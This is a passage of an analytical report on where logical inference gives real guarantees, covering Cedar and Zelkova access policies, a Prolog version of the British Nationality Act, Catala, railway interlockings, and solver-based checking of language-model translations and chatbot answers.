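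If the system had increasingly taught itself, the number of axioms added per person-year should also have risen much more steeply than it did. A million axioms in 100 person-years is 10,000 per person-year. If "tens of millions" means 20 to 50 million, the figure for the whole project up to 2023 is 10,000 to 25,000. The comparison is rough, since later assertions may be more general and the person-years include programming. Cycorp also tried larger teams, but total output generally fell because the work became less coherent and the chains of reporting got longer.

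Lenat would have replied that nobody had attempted the task before and that the method could still be right even if the forecast date was wrong. By his own account, he knew when he started in 1984 that the chance of success was small. In his 1995 paper, he asked how far users would get without this kind of common sense, and answered, "Nobody knows; the question will be settled empirically."

Very little independent testing has addressed that question. Both papers come from the head of the project, and neither reports results on a test that outsiders set and marked. Project Halo was such a test, and Cycorp's system came last of three by a small margin, with no measurable gain from its much larger knowledge base. But the exam was about chemistry, Cycorp's engineers had only four months, and the organisers thought the result might reflect the team's difficulty in using the knowledge already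 in Cyc. That difficulty is itself a problem of scale, because a million statements about everyday life are of little use to a chemistry system unless someone can find the relevant ones and connect them to the new rules. In 2004 Cycorp had also not yet shown that it could merge the new chemistry knowledge back into Cyc.

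## Where have the guarantees proved useful?

The chemical laws in Project Halo and most of Cyc's assertions describe the world, so they can be false even when people write them carefully. Other rules, such as a company's access policy, create the facts they describe. If the policy states that interns may not create task lists, then they may not, and the only possible error is that the company wanted something else. Amazon uses deduction from rules of this kind on a very large scale. Legislation has similar authority, though a program can contain only a translation of it. In railway signalling, engineers agree on safety rules before anyone writes the control software.

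### Deciding who may open a file

Every shared application has to control what each user may do. Developers often write these rules in ordinary program code, where a misplaced "not" can open a private file to strangers. Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), lets developers write them as separate policies instead. The application sends each request to a program called the authorizer, which evaluates the policies and returns "allow" or "deny" (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024, *Cedar*). This arrangement has the same two parts as an expert system, with the policies as the knowledge base and the authorizer as the inference engine, though people don't usually call it one.

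Cedar allows a request if at least one "permit" policy applies to it and no "forbid" policy does. Rule 2 of the prescribing system has the same form, since its "not unsafe" condition also depends on something being absent. A missing allergy record doesn't make amoxicillin safe for Ann, but the closed-world assumption is true by definition for Cedar's policies themselves, because a request is forbidden only if someone has written a policy against it.

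Cedar's authorizer can still allow a request it should deny if its data is incomplete. Cutler and colleagues use a to-do list application, TinyTodo, in which one policy lets every user create a list and another forbids it for interns. If Aaron is an intern but nobody has added him to the interns' team, the authorizer will let him create a list. A spelling mistake in a policy can have the same effect. According to *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024), the authorizer ignores any policy that produces an error when it runs, so a forbid policy that refers to a file's "pwner" instead of its "owner" would not block the requests it was meant to block. Developers can prevent this with Cedar's validator, which checks policies against a declared list of types and attributes. A policy it accepts will never cause a type error on requests and data that match the list.

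### One question about every possible request

AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* gives the example of a photo-sharing application. Its policy lets a user view a photo in two cases: the user owns it, or the file name ends in ".png" or ".jpg" and the photo isn't private. To make this easier to read, a developer splits it into three policies:

- Permit owners to view their photos.
- Permit anyone to view files whose names end in ".png" or ".jpg".
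- Forbid anyone to view private photos.

Do the new policies allow exactly the same requests as the old one? Let O mean that the user owns the photo, I that the name has one of the two endings, and P that the photo is private. With ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", the two versions are:

- Old: O ∨ (I ∧ ¬P)
- New: (O ∨ I) ∧ ¬P

If the new version allows a request, the photo isn't private, and either the user owns it or its name has the right ending. The old version allows the request in both cases, so the new one never allows anything extra. But when a user asks for her own private photo, O and P are both true, and the old version allows the request while the new one denies it, so the developer has locked owners out of their own private photos.

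This argument covers every user and every photo, including those that don't exist yet. A tester who tried a few requests would find the mistake only if one of them involved an owner and a private photo. She could check all eight combinations of O, I and P, but she would first have to notice that only these three matter.

Cedar's analysis tool automatically compares two versions of a set of policies. It builds a formula that is true of any request that one version allows and the other denies, and passes the formula to an SMT solver. If the solver finds such a request, the tool gives it to the developer as a counterexample. If the solver proves that none exists, the versions are equivalent. Here the tool reports that the new version is "less permissive". AWS then replaces the general ban with an exception to the second policy, and the tool confirms that the result is equivalent to the original.

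AWS describes the original policy as covering public PNG and JPEG files. A public photo called "holiday.jpeg" has neither of the endings that the policy checks for, so only its owner can view it under either version. The tool correctly reports that the two versions are equivalent, because it compares the new policies with the old one and has no information about what the developer meant. Someone would have to write that intention down separately. *AutoCedar* (2026) points out that people can write many such requirements as Cedar policies too, and the tool can then check whether one set of policies allows everything that another does. *AutoCedar* uses this to check policies that a language model has written.

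#### Why the solver finishes

Cutler and colleagues tested the tool on policies for three example applications. On average, it took 75 milliseconds to translate and solve a question. They had designed the language to allow this, for example by leaving out general loops.

Groups caused a harder problem. In Cedar, a team can belong to another team, but two teams can't belong to each other. Without this restriction, the solver may return an impossible counterexample in which teams A and B each belong to the other. But a rule that no team may contain itself is a statement about all teams, and such statements make the problem undecidable, so the solver may time out. Cutler and colleagues noticed that a policy refers to only finitely many users, teams and files when it runs, and that it is enough to state the restriction for those. They proved on paper that the resulting translation is sound and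 complete for comparing policies. AWS has since published proofs in Lean.

### A proved model and a tested program

The authorizer that customers run is written in Rust for speed and safety, and nobody has proved it correct. Disselkoen and colleagues instead wrote a simpler version in Lean, which they call the model, and proved seven properties of it, including that a request is always denied if any forbid policy applies and that the order of the policies never affects the decision. The model has 1,673 lines, the proofs have 5,714 and the Rust code has 15,693.

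They check the Rust code against the model with differential random testing. Every day, a program generates millions of policies, sets of data and requests, and compares the two versions' answers. They also test some properties of the Rust code directly, such as whether a policy keeps its meaning when the software prints it and reads it back.

| Method | Bugs found | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the model and proofs in Lean | 4 | The validator could run forever. |
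| Comparing the Rust code with the model | 10 | The Rust code accepted IP addresses containing octal (base 8) numbers, which the model rejected. |
| Testing the Rust code directly | 11 | The software sometimes left out brackets after a "not" when it printed a policy. |

Random testing had missed the endless loop because the inputs that trigger it are so rare. Disselkoen and colleagues list eight other bugs that the testing missed. In one of them, the Rust code made a mistake with "in", the operation that tests whether a user belongs to a group. Many policies depend on that test, including the one about interns. The developers have corrected all the listed bugs, but a customer's guarantee still consists of a proof about the model and a great deal of evidence that the Rust code behaves like the model. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026), which proposes a rival method, rightly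 says that both approaches "relocate" the need for trust rather than remove it. Its method generates C code along with a machine-checked proof, but for a narrower range of rules.

Amazon could have run the Lean model instead of the Rust code. In the random tests, the model took a median of 6 microseconds per request and the Rust code took 10, even though verified engines are often slow. Disselkoen and colleagues chose Rust because few programmers know Lean, it lacks many useful libraries, and the C code it generates would be hard to debug.

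The best evidence that the method helps is that the team found and fixed many of the bugs before release. The evidence about customers is weaker. AWS reports about 1.17 million downloads and says companies such as MongoDB use Cedar in production. In October 2025, CNCF, a foundation that supports open-source cloud software, accepted Cedar at its "Sandbox" level, for early-stage projects. None of this measures how many wrong permissions Cedar has prevented.

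### Zelkova and the meaning of "public"

AWS customers have long controlled access to their files and servers with an older policy language. In *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, Backes, Bolignano and colleagues describe Zelkova, a tool that translates those policies into logic and checks them with SMT solvers. It answers questions such as whether someone who hasn't logged in can reach a file. The problem is PSPACE-complete, so in the worst case it is probably harder than NP-complete problems. In practice, Zelkova sends each question to several solvers, and according to the abstract of a talk titled *Zelkova*, the tool handles over a billion solver queries a day.

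Zelkova's problems are much smaller than the ones Cyc's general prover failed on. Each question concerns a customer's access policies, which are tiny next to Cyc's knowledge base, so Amazon can handle this huge volume by solving each problem separately.

Another talk abstract, *Semantic Analysis of AWS Access Control*, says that Zelkova is the basis of Block Public Access, a feature that stops customers from accidentally opening their storage to the world. To build it, Amazon had to define "public". D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues (2024) explain in *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* that a policy counts as public if, among other conditions, it allows access from more than a certain number of IP addresses. The solver's answer is exact, but only about whether a policy meets Amazon's definition. If the limit were 1,000, a policy that exposed medical records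 to 900 strangers would not count as public under this condition.

Zelkova can also help owners compare a policy with what they intended. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* describes a service that reduces a complex policy to a short list of statements about who has access. An owner who sees an unfamiliar company on the list can tell that something is wrong without understanding the policy.

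Amazon argues that proof is better than simpler checks because it covers all requests, and *Proving security at scale with automated reasoning* (All Things Distributed, 2019) contrasts this with heuristics and pattern matching. *Stop Guessing and Start Proving* builds a simplified version of Zelkova and argues that its formal guarantees are probably unnecessary for this problem. That is a fair point about the crudest errors, since a text search can find a policy that simply admits everyone. The mistake in the photo example is harder to catch that way, because each of the three policies looks sensible and the mistake comes from how they combine. A count of real misconfigurations that Zelkova caught and a simple search missed would help settle this, but Amazon's evidence is mostly about how much people use the tool.

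### Nationality law as a logic program

In the summer of 1983, Fariba Sadri, a student at Imperial College in London, spent two months translating about 50 of the 73 pages of a new British citizenship law into Prolog rules, without legal help. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes the resulting program, which has about 500 rules. About 150 of them ran on the small computers then available.

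Section 1 of the Act makes a person a British citizen if he or she was born in the United Kingdom after the Act came into force and had a parent who was a citizen or was settled there. In a sample session, a user asks whether Peter was a citizen on 16 January 1984. The program works backward, asks for the facts it needs, and derives the answer as follows:

1. On 31 December 1982, Peter's father William was a citizen of the United Kingdom and Colonies and had the right to live in the country. He therefore became a British citizen when the Act came into force the next day.
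2. Peter was born in the United Kingdom on 3 May 1983, when William was a citizen, so Peter became a citizen at birth.
3. Peter is alive and has neither renounced his citizenship nor lost it, so he was a citizen on 16 January 1984.

The user can ask why the program needs a fact or how it reached a conclusion, and see the relevant rule. The program guarantees that Peter's citizenship follows from Sadri's rules and the user's answers. Some of those answers need expertise, such as whether William had the right to live in the country, which depends on an earlier immigration law that the program didn't contain.

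Translating the Act took trial and error. Sadri first wrote a rule about who is a parent of whom, but a later section lets a child become legitimate when the parents marry, which can give the child a legal father. "Parent" therefore had to become "parent on a certain date", along with every rule that mentioned parents. Sergot and colleagues write that once there were hundreds of rules, whether a change was easy depended largely on luck.

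#### The abandoned baby

The Act treats a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". A programmer might translate this as "the baby is a citizen if the program can't derive that it has no qualifying parent", and then use negation as failure again to define "has no qualifying parent". For a baby whose parents nobody knows, the steps would be:

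1. The program can't derive that the baby has a qualifying parent.
2. By negation as failure, it concludes that the baby has no qualifying parent.
3. The exception therefore applies, and the program doesn't make the baby a citizen.

Under the Act, a baby whose parents are unknown should become a citizen. Sergot and colleagues therefore required positive evidence for the exception, which applies only if both parents are known and neither qualifies. If the parents are unknown, the program can't derive the exception, so it concludes that the baby is a citizen. Without this requirement, the program would have given the wrong answer for exactly the babies the section protects, even with a perfect inference engine.

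The exercise also exposed a gap in the law. If someone later identifies the parents and neither qualifies, the reason for the baby's citizenship disappears, but the Act has no provision for withdrawing the citizenship. Sergot and colleagues demonstrated the program to officials who had helped draft the Act, and suggested that drafters could use such programs to test a law before it took effect.

Sergot and colleagues never intended their British Nationality Act program to become a working service, and they tested it on only a limited number of real and imaginary people. COHUBICOL's *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)*, a later review of legal technology, calls it a proof of concept. The program is useful as evidence that a logical language can express much of a real law, but it can't show whether officials would make better decisions with it.

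An official would also need up-to-date rules. In 1983, the year of Sadri's translation, Parliament passed a separate law on the Falkland Islands that extended the Act. Sergot and colleagues warned that negation as failure is unsafe if someone can become a citizen in a way the Act doesn't cover. A consolidated text of the *British Nationality Act 1981* (1981) carries a warning that the editors of the government's legislation website have not yet made all the changes, so even a perfect translation of that text would be out of date.

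### Catala and the exceptions in benefits law

Tax and benefit laws often give a general rule in one place and its exceptions in others. In France, families with enough dependent children received the same benefits whatever their income until a 2015 reform reduced the amount for wealthy households. If a programmer adds the reform as a second ordinary rule, the program produces two different amounts for a wealthy household. To avoid this, she has to add "unless the household is wealthy" to the general rule, and change that rule again for every later exception.

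Catala, a programming language for laws with general rules and exceptions, lets a programmer leave the general rule as it is and write each exception separately. *CUTECat* (2024), a paper on testing Catala programs, explains that this follows default logic, in which a conclusion holds unless an exception applies. The code sits beside the legal text in one document, so a lawyer and a programmer can check one against the other line by line. In Colorado's benefits system, by contrast, programmers translated the law into decision tables that departed from it hundreds of times.

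Catala also prevents some ordinary programming errors. Many languages store decimal fractions only approximately, so 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly larger than 0.3. A household whose income is exactly at a limit could lose money because of such a rounding error. Catala avoids this by using exact numbers.

*Catala* (2021) reports that the entire French family benefits calculation was translated into the Catala language in about 1,500 lines, including the text of the law. The translation runs an online calculator, and the paper reports that lawyers received the language positively. The case study shows that the method can handle a complicated real benefit. But Catala's guarantee assumes the reading of the law that the lawyer and programmer agreed on. If both misunderstand an article, the program will apply their misunderstanding to every family. Comparing the error rates of Catala and ordinary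 benefits software would provide better evidence than lawyers' approval.

### A second opinion on railway signals

A railway interlocking stops signals and points (the movable rails that direct a train) from sending two trains into each other's path. In 1985, Alcatel Austria began developing an electronic interlocking called ELEKTRA. *The ELEKTRA railway signalling system* (Kantz and Koza, 1995) describes it as having two channels with different designs. One channel controls the railway, and the other, an expert system called a safety bag, checks each command before it takes effect. An early prototype of the safety bag had about 100 to 200 safety rules.

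Suppose the control program wants to turn a signal green. A safety bag might reject the command in any of these cases:

- A train is on the section of track behind the signal.
- The points on the route are not locked.
- The interlocking has already set another route that crosses this one.

The safety bag's task is simpler than the control program's, much as checking a derivation is simpler than finding one. The control program has to find routes, move the points in the right order and respond to the staff, while the safety bag only has to recognise dangerous commands. The prototype used production rules, so the theorems about deduction don't apply to it directly. But a rule that can only reject commands works much like a logical constraint, because it changes nothing that another rule depends on.

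If the rules are right and the safety bag works, no command that breaks the rules can take effect, whatever errors the control program contains. Even if the safety bag sometimes fails, the combination can be much safer than either part. For example, if one in 100,000 of the control program's commands were dangerous and the safety bag missed one in 1,000 of those, only one command in 100 million would be both dangerous and accepted. This assumes that the two fail independently. But if a broken sensor reports that an occupied section is empty, both will probably make the same mistake, and they will also share any error in the railway's own safety rules.

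ELEKTRA's use on real railways is stronger evidence than a laboratory demonstration, but Kantz and Koza wrote for the manufacturer. The system also has triplicated hardware to keep it running, so even a perfect safety record wouldn't show how much the rules contributed.

### What the useful cases have in common

Four conditions make the guarantees useful in these systems, and each of them fails somewhere else:

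| Condition | Where it holds | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The rules are themselves the authority, or come from a settled design | A Cedar policy decides what is permitted. | A rule about a drug can't change what the drug does. |
| The vocabulary is closed | An interlocking deals with a fixed list of tracks, points and signals. | MYCIN had no way to represent a patient's death. |
| The inputs are complete and recorded | An application normally knows who owns a photo. | A blank allergy record may mean that nobody asked. |
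| The logic is restricted enough for the engine to finish | Cedar has no general loops. | Cyc's general prover kept timing out. |

The conditions can hold to different degrees. The Nationality Act is the authority on citizenship, but Sadri's rules are a translation of it, so the first condition holds less firmly for her program than for Cedar. XCON's vocabulary was closed on any given day, but Digital kept adding products to it.

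The guarantees are also more useful when a refusal does little harm. When Cedar wrongly denies access, a user can complain to an administrator, and when a safety bag wrongly rejects a green signal, a train waits. The designers of both systems could therefore make them refuse in doubtful cases. A benefits office can't treat refusal as harmless, because a family may need the money for food.

#### "Good character" and "reasonable excuse"

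The Nationality Act uses phrases such as "good character", "reasonable excuse" and "sufficient knowledge of English" without defining them. The second condition fails here, because no list of facts settles whether an excuse is reasonable.

Amazon had the same difficulty with "public" and solved it by choosing a number, which it could do because Block Public Access is its own product. A programmer who defined "good character" as having no more than two speeding fines would be making law without the authority to do so. She could instead base a rule of thumb on past decisions, but Sergot and colleagues note that such rules may not cover every case. The engine's deductions would be valid, but a court could reject the rule they relied on.

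Sergot and colleagues chose a more modest solution. Their program assumes that the vague condition holds and includes it in the answer, for example "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character". The guarantee still holds because the conditional statement follows from the rules, but a person has to judge whether Peter is of good character.

How much the logic contributes depends on the case. The vague phrases occur only at the lowest level of the Act's definitions, and Peter's claim through his father involved none of them. In a case with a complicated family history and one question of judgement, the program can draw most of the necessary conclusions and show an official exactly what she has to decide. If the whole dispute is about whether an excuse was reasonable, the program can only leave that question for her to decide.

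## What do the guarantees cover when a language model is involved?

Fariba Sadri needed two months to turn a citizenship law into rules by hand. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can draft rules from ordinary text far faster. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. The models handle everyday language well, but the training doesn't guarantee that what they write is true. In *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty*, Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2025) describe the tension between language models, which are probabilistic, and formal verification, which requires deterministic guarantees.

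Developers combine a language model with an inference engine in three main ways. In the prescribing system, they would look like this:

- **The model writes the knowledge base.** It reads the hospital's guidelines and produces rules 1 and 2.
- **The model translates the question.** A doctor types "Can Ann have amoxicillin?", and the model turns this into the query MayBeGiven(amoxicillin, Ann).
- **The engine checks the model's answer.** A chatbot tells the doctor that Ann may have amoxicillin. A model translates that sentence into logic, and the engine tests whether the knowledge base entails it.

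| Arrangement | What soundness covers | What depends on the formalisation | Who a mistake affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes the knowledge base | Conclusions follow from the rules as written | Whether the rules match the guidelines | Every patient the rule applies to |
| The model translates the question | The answer to the formal query follows | Whether the query is what the doctor asked | One patient |
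| The engine checks the answer | The formal claim follows | Whether the claim matches the sentence the doctor reads | One patient |

The soundness theorem applies only after the model translates the question into a formal query. If the hospital has two patients called Ann and the model picks the wrong one, the engine produces a valid derivation about the wrong patient, and even a verified certificate checker will accept it. A mistranslated question is also harder to find later than a wrong rule, because the rule stays in a file that a pharmacist can read, while the query may disappear when the doctor closes the window. A system can reduce the risk of an unnoticed mistranslation by showing the doctor the query in plain English, with the patient's date of birth, before it answers.

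### The case for joining the two

Lenat and Marcus argued in 2023 that any trustworthy general AI would have to combine language models with a more formal system such as Cyc. They wrote that language models produce text that is plausible but not necessarily correct. ChatGPT gave them contradictory answers about *Romeo and Juliet*, first that Romeo commits suicide at the end, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. When a physician asked it for a source, it made up an article and attributed it to real researchers and a real journal. Cyc can provide its real sources but is weaker at ordinary language, so the two systems seem complementary.

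The difficulty is in connecting them. Lenat and Marcus themselves compare "Every Swede has a king" with "Every Swede has a mother". The two sentences have the same grammar, but they need different logical forms:

- There is a king *k* such that, for every Swede *s*, *k* is the king of *s*.
- For every Swede *s*, there is a mother *m* such that *m* is the mother of *s*.

People choose the right form because they know about kings and mothers. A language model has to make the same choice before Cyc receives the sentence, so the translation already requires some of the common sense that Cyc was supposed to provide.

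Tudor and colleagues describe the combination with Cyc only as an idea for the future, and consider Cyc too complex and too closed. They propose the open-source reasoner s(CASP) instead, and some of them have built chatbots with it. A language model translates what the user says into logical predicates, s(CASP) reasons with them, and the model translates the result back into English. If a user is talking about *Titanic*, for example, the chatbot can use a rule that finds films with a shared actor to suggest talking about *Catch Me If You Can* next, because Leonardo DiCaprio is in both.

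The language model also writes some of the knowledge in this chatbot. For example, it wrote that *The Dark Knight Rises* is a relevant topic after *Titanic*, because in each a hero sacrifices himself for others. s(CASP) can reason soundly from that statement, but the only support for the statement is the model's output. In a conversation about films, a bad suggestion does no harm. The same arrangement in a hospital would need a way to check the statements the model writes.

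### A knowledge base for $10.50

Garrido-Merchán and Puente (2025), in *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence*, had language models write expert systems in Prolog. The user names a topic, such as Plato. A program asks the model for related concepts and the relations between them, stores each as a Prolog fact, and repeats the request for every new concept. Garrido-Merchán and Puente estimate that a run with up to 30 concepts per request and two rounds of expansion takes about an hour, costs $10.50 and produces about 25,000 facts. In Cyc's first decade, writing 25,000 assertions took an average of two and a half person-years. This comparison overstates the language model's advantage, because Cyc's developers were writing general knowledge that nobody had written down before.

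Garrido-Merchán and Puente generated knowledge bases on 25 topics in history, literature and philosophy, and checked ten random lines from each against encyclopedias and academic sources. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had 2 wrong lines out of 250, and GPT-4.1 had 1. At 2 in 250, a knowledge base of 25,000 facts would contain about 200 false ones. Because the sample is small, the true error rate could be nearly 3%, which would mean about 700 false facts.

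A hospital couldn't count on the same accuracy, because Plato, Kafka and the French Revolution are among the most written-about subjects in the world. Many of the generated lines are also hard to get wrong because they contain very little information, for example that something is a concept or that two concepts are related. Checking a sample of what the model wrote can't show what it left out. A model that produced 250 correct statements about penicillins but omitted the rule about allergies would score 100% on this test.

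Garrido-Merchán and Puente also compared 76 facts with Wikidata, a large public database, and the software confirmed only 36. Wikidata seemed to contradict another 26, but 24 of those were correct. In one case, the software failed to confirm that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* because it had looked up the 1948 film instead of the play. Wikidata could not settle the remaining 14. Of the other 62, 60 were right. The test shows that even simple facts are hard to check automatically, because a name like "hamlet" in a knowledge base doesn't determine which *Hamlet* it stands for.

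These knowledge bases contain facts and hardly any rules. A line such as "implies(a, b)" only records a relation between two names, and Prolog won't derive b from a unless somebody adds a rule to do so. As a final test, Garrido-Merchán and Puente loaded 25 generated files into Prolog and queried each for a single concept. Every query ran without an error, so the files are well formed, but the test involved no chain of reasoning. Writing rules with exceptions, which caused so much trouble in Colorado, is a harder test for a language model.

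Other developers give the model a document to formalise, so that a person can compare each rule with the sentence it came from. In *ATA* (2025), a model formalises a set of terms and conditions once, and experts can correct the result before anyone uses it. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), a model turns written instructions for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) into Cedar policies. Software checks each draft for syntax errors, contradictions and policies that have no effect, but another language model checks whether the draft keeps the meaning of the instructions.

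### How translations go wrong

Suppose a guideline states that amoxicillin may be given only to patients without a penicillin allergy. The correct translation is:

MayBeGiven(amoxicillin, *p*) → not AllergicTo(*p*, penicillins)

A model that overlooks the word "only" might reverse the arrow:

not AllergicTo(*p*, penicillins) → MayBeGiven(amoxicillin, *p*)

The engine derives from the second version that Bea, who has a viral infection and no allergies, may be given amoxicillin. The formula is grammatical and contradicts nothing, so it would pass both a syntax check and a consistency check.

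Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, list the mistakes that earlier researchers have found in such translations. Models confuse "all" with "some", drop or reverse a "not", misuse "and", "or" and "if", omit premises, and add clauses that the text doesn't contain. Clark and Katz's program looks for these mistakes by deriving a second translation without a language model:

1. A hand-built grammar of English works out the possible readings of the sentence.
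2. A fixed program turns each reading into a logical formula.
3. An SMT solver tests whether the language model's formula is equivalent to any of them.

The program accepts the formula if any reading of the sentence matches it. It rejects the formula only if it has examined every reading and none matches. Otherwise it abstains, for example when the sentence contains a construction it can't handle. Clark and Katz report near-perfect accuracy on the formulas it does decide.

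A match means that the formula expresses some permissible reading of the sentence, which may not be the one the writer meant. Grammatically, "Every Swede has a mother" can also mean that one woman is the mother of all Swedes, and a program that accepts any grammatical reading would accept that reading too. Clark and Katz cite an audit in which up to 48% of sentences had more than one legitimate reading, so ambiguity is common even in text that people have prepared for translation into logic. The certificates also assume that every reading the grammar and the fixed program produce is legitimate.

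Correcting a bad translation is difficult even with help. When Clark and Katz asked language models to repair rejected formulas, the repair rate was 4.8% without feedback, 22.8% with feedback, and 62.6% when they showed the models the closest acceptable reading.

In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett use another method, which needs no grammar. A model formalises a statute, translates the formula back into English, and formalises that English again. A solver then tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. They tried this on Texas laws about transportation and about parks and wildlife. If the formulas differ, at least one step went wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence that the steps were right, because an error in the first formula can carry through to the second. In the amoxicillin example, the reversed formula becomes "any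 patient without a penicillin allergy may be given amoxicillin", and a correct translation of that sentence gives the same reversed formula. Someone would have to compare the new English sentence with the original to notice the error.

A language model can also hide an error in a proof by correcting it during translation. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' mathematical proofs into the proof assistant Lean and checks them there. Of the 137 proofs in its evaluation, 57 contained at least one wrong step. If the model silently corrects such a step, Lean will accept a proof that the student didn't write. The evaluation therefore has experts judge separately whether the system's verdict was right and whether the translation preserved what the student wrote.

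How much a translation error matters depends on what the system does with the translation. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) is about proving programs correct. It reports a manual check of 108 formalised steps, which found mistakes such as omitted conditions. These steps only guide the search for a proof, so a mistake wastes time but can't make the final result unsound. In the prescribing system, the same mistake in a rule could directly affect the advice about Ann.

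### Checking a chatbot's answers

Amazon Web Services sells Automated Reasoning checks, a service that tests a chatbot's answers against a company's written policies. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) reported that the method "exceeds 99% soundness". A later version of the paper, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how the method works and gives the counts behind that figure.

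A language model first translates the policy document into a set of logical rules, M, which experts can review. When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the exchange into premises P and a conclusion C. A solver compares the three translations. In the default setting, the system reports an ambiguous translation unless all three agree. If they do, the solver tests the claim against the rules and returns the first of these results that applies:

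| Result | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | M ⊨ not P | The rules rule out the situation described |
| Invalid | M ∪ P ⊨ not C | The rules contradict the answer |
| Valid | M ∪ P ⊨ C | The answer follows from the rules |
| Satisfiable | Neither C nor not C follows | The answer may be right or wrong |

The order matters because contradictory premises entail everything. If the solver tested for "valid" first, it would approve any answer about an impossible situation.

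An and colleagues illustrate the service with a park whose low-season price is $37.50. Seniors get 40% off and pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half the fee with credits, which cost 60 cents per dollar and come in packs of five, but anyone who uses credits gets at most 25% off. A 10% tax applies to the "final expense". A senior has $35.40, and the chatbot tells her that this isn't enough. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both judged the answer correct, because the price without credits is $35.75. The solver found a cheaper way to pay:

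1. With 25% off and the processing fee, admission costs $37.50 × 0.75 + $10 = $38.125.
2. She buys 15 credits for $9 and pays the other $23.125 in cash, which makes $32.125.
3. With 10% tax, she spends $35.34.

She can therefore get in if the "final expense" is what she actually spends. If the park meant to tax the whole $38.125 fee, the total would be $35.94 and the chatbot would be right. The solver's arithmetic is correct on either reading, and choosing between them is a matter of formalisation.

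#### What the tests found

An and colleagues tested the service on questions about 59 documents, using 377 correct answers and 186 that it should not approve. They made most of the bad answers by altering good ones, for example by removing a necessary condition. They ran every case three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions, and nobody reviewed the model-written rules beforehand. They compared the service with language models acting as judges and with two earlier systems, LINC and Logic-LM, that translate text into logic for a solver.

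| Method | Good answers approved, out of 1,131 | Bad answers approved, out of 558 | Share of approved answers that were bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's service, three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 5.6% |
| Amazon's service, one translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8% |
| Three language models as judges, all agree | 366 | 30 | 7.6% |
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 1.3% |
| Logic-LM | 210 | 33 | 13.6% |

In its strictest setting, the service approved 179 answers, or about 11%, and withheld approval from 85% of the good ones. It rejected some of these and left others undecided, but either way someone has to revise the answer or pass the question to a person. Three language models that judged the answers directly approved more than twice as many good ones, and their approvals were only slightly less reliable. Unlike the service, they don't produce formal rules or counterexamples that a reviewer can examine.

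LINC could not formalise 696 of the 1,689 cases, and Logic-LM could not formalise 1,149. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) calls systems like Logic-LM an effective countermeasure to language models' false statements, particularly for mathematical tasks and puzzles. A puzzle usually states everything the solver needs, but company policies and government guidance leave much more unstated, which may explain why Logic-LM did so badly on these cases.

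The test has some weaknesses. It comes from the company that sells the service, the altered dataset isn't public, and, as An and colleagues acknowledge, mechanically altered answers may not resemble the mistakes chatbots make.

Requiring proof helped more in *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026), a study of computer programs. A language model judged whether 206 programs, half of them correct, did what they were supposed to do. It was wrong on 58, mostly because it rejected correct programs. Another system gave a verdict only when it could support it with a formal proof, and 92% of its verdicts were right. A verdict can be wrong despite a valid proof if the formal specification states the wrong requirement.

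### What "99% soundness" means

An inference engine's soundness is a theorem, which a single counterexample would refute. An and colleagues use the word for a rate that they measured:

1 − (bad answers approved ÷ all decisions) = 1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%

The ten mistakes can come from wrong rules or wrong translations, so they don't refute the soundness of the solver. But they show that the solver's soundness theorem doesn't cover the whole service.

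The measure also counts every answer that the service declined to approve as a success for soundness, so a program that approved nothing would score 100%. An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention, and also report the share of good answers approved. They chose the soundness measure because their customers run chatbots that handle thousands of exchanges a day and want to know how often a request will lead to a wrong approval. A customer reading an approved answer instead wants to know how likely that answer is to be wrong. In the test, 10 of the 179 approved answers were wrong, or about one in 18.

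That probability also depends on the chatbot. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and a checker approves 1% of the wrong answers and half of the right ones. It approves 1 wrong answer and 450 right ones, so 1 of 451 approved answers is wrong. If the chatbot gets 300 answers wrong, the same checker approves 3 wrong answers and 350 right ones, so 3 of 353 are wrong. The risk to the reader is almost four times as high, although nobody has changed the checker. The table repeats the calculation with the rates from Amazon's test:

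| Checker | Wrong answers per 1,000 | Wrong answers approved | Right answers approved | Share of approved answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves 1% of wrong and 50% of right answers | 100 | 1 | 450 | 0.2% |
| Approves 1% of wrong and 50% of right answers | 300 | 3 | 350 | 0.8% |
| Approves 1.8% of wrong and 14.9% of right answers | 100 | 1.8 | 134 | 1.3% |
| Approves 1.8% of wrong and 14.9% of right answers | 300 | 5.4 | 105 | 4.9% |

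By Amazon's definition, all four rows have a soundness above 99.4%.

Asking several models for a translation reduced the share of bad answers the service approved from 4.8% with one translation to 1.8% with three. If the three translations failed independently, the share would be about 0.01%. All three rely on the same policy rules, so agreement between them can't reveal a wrong rule. The models may also misread a sentence in the same way.

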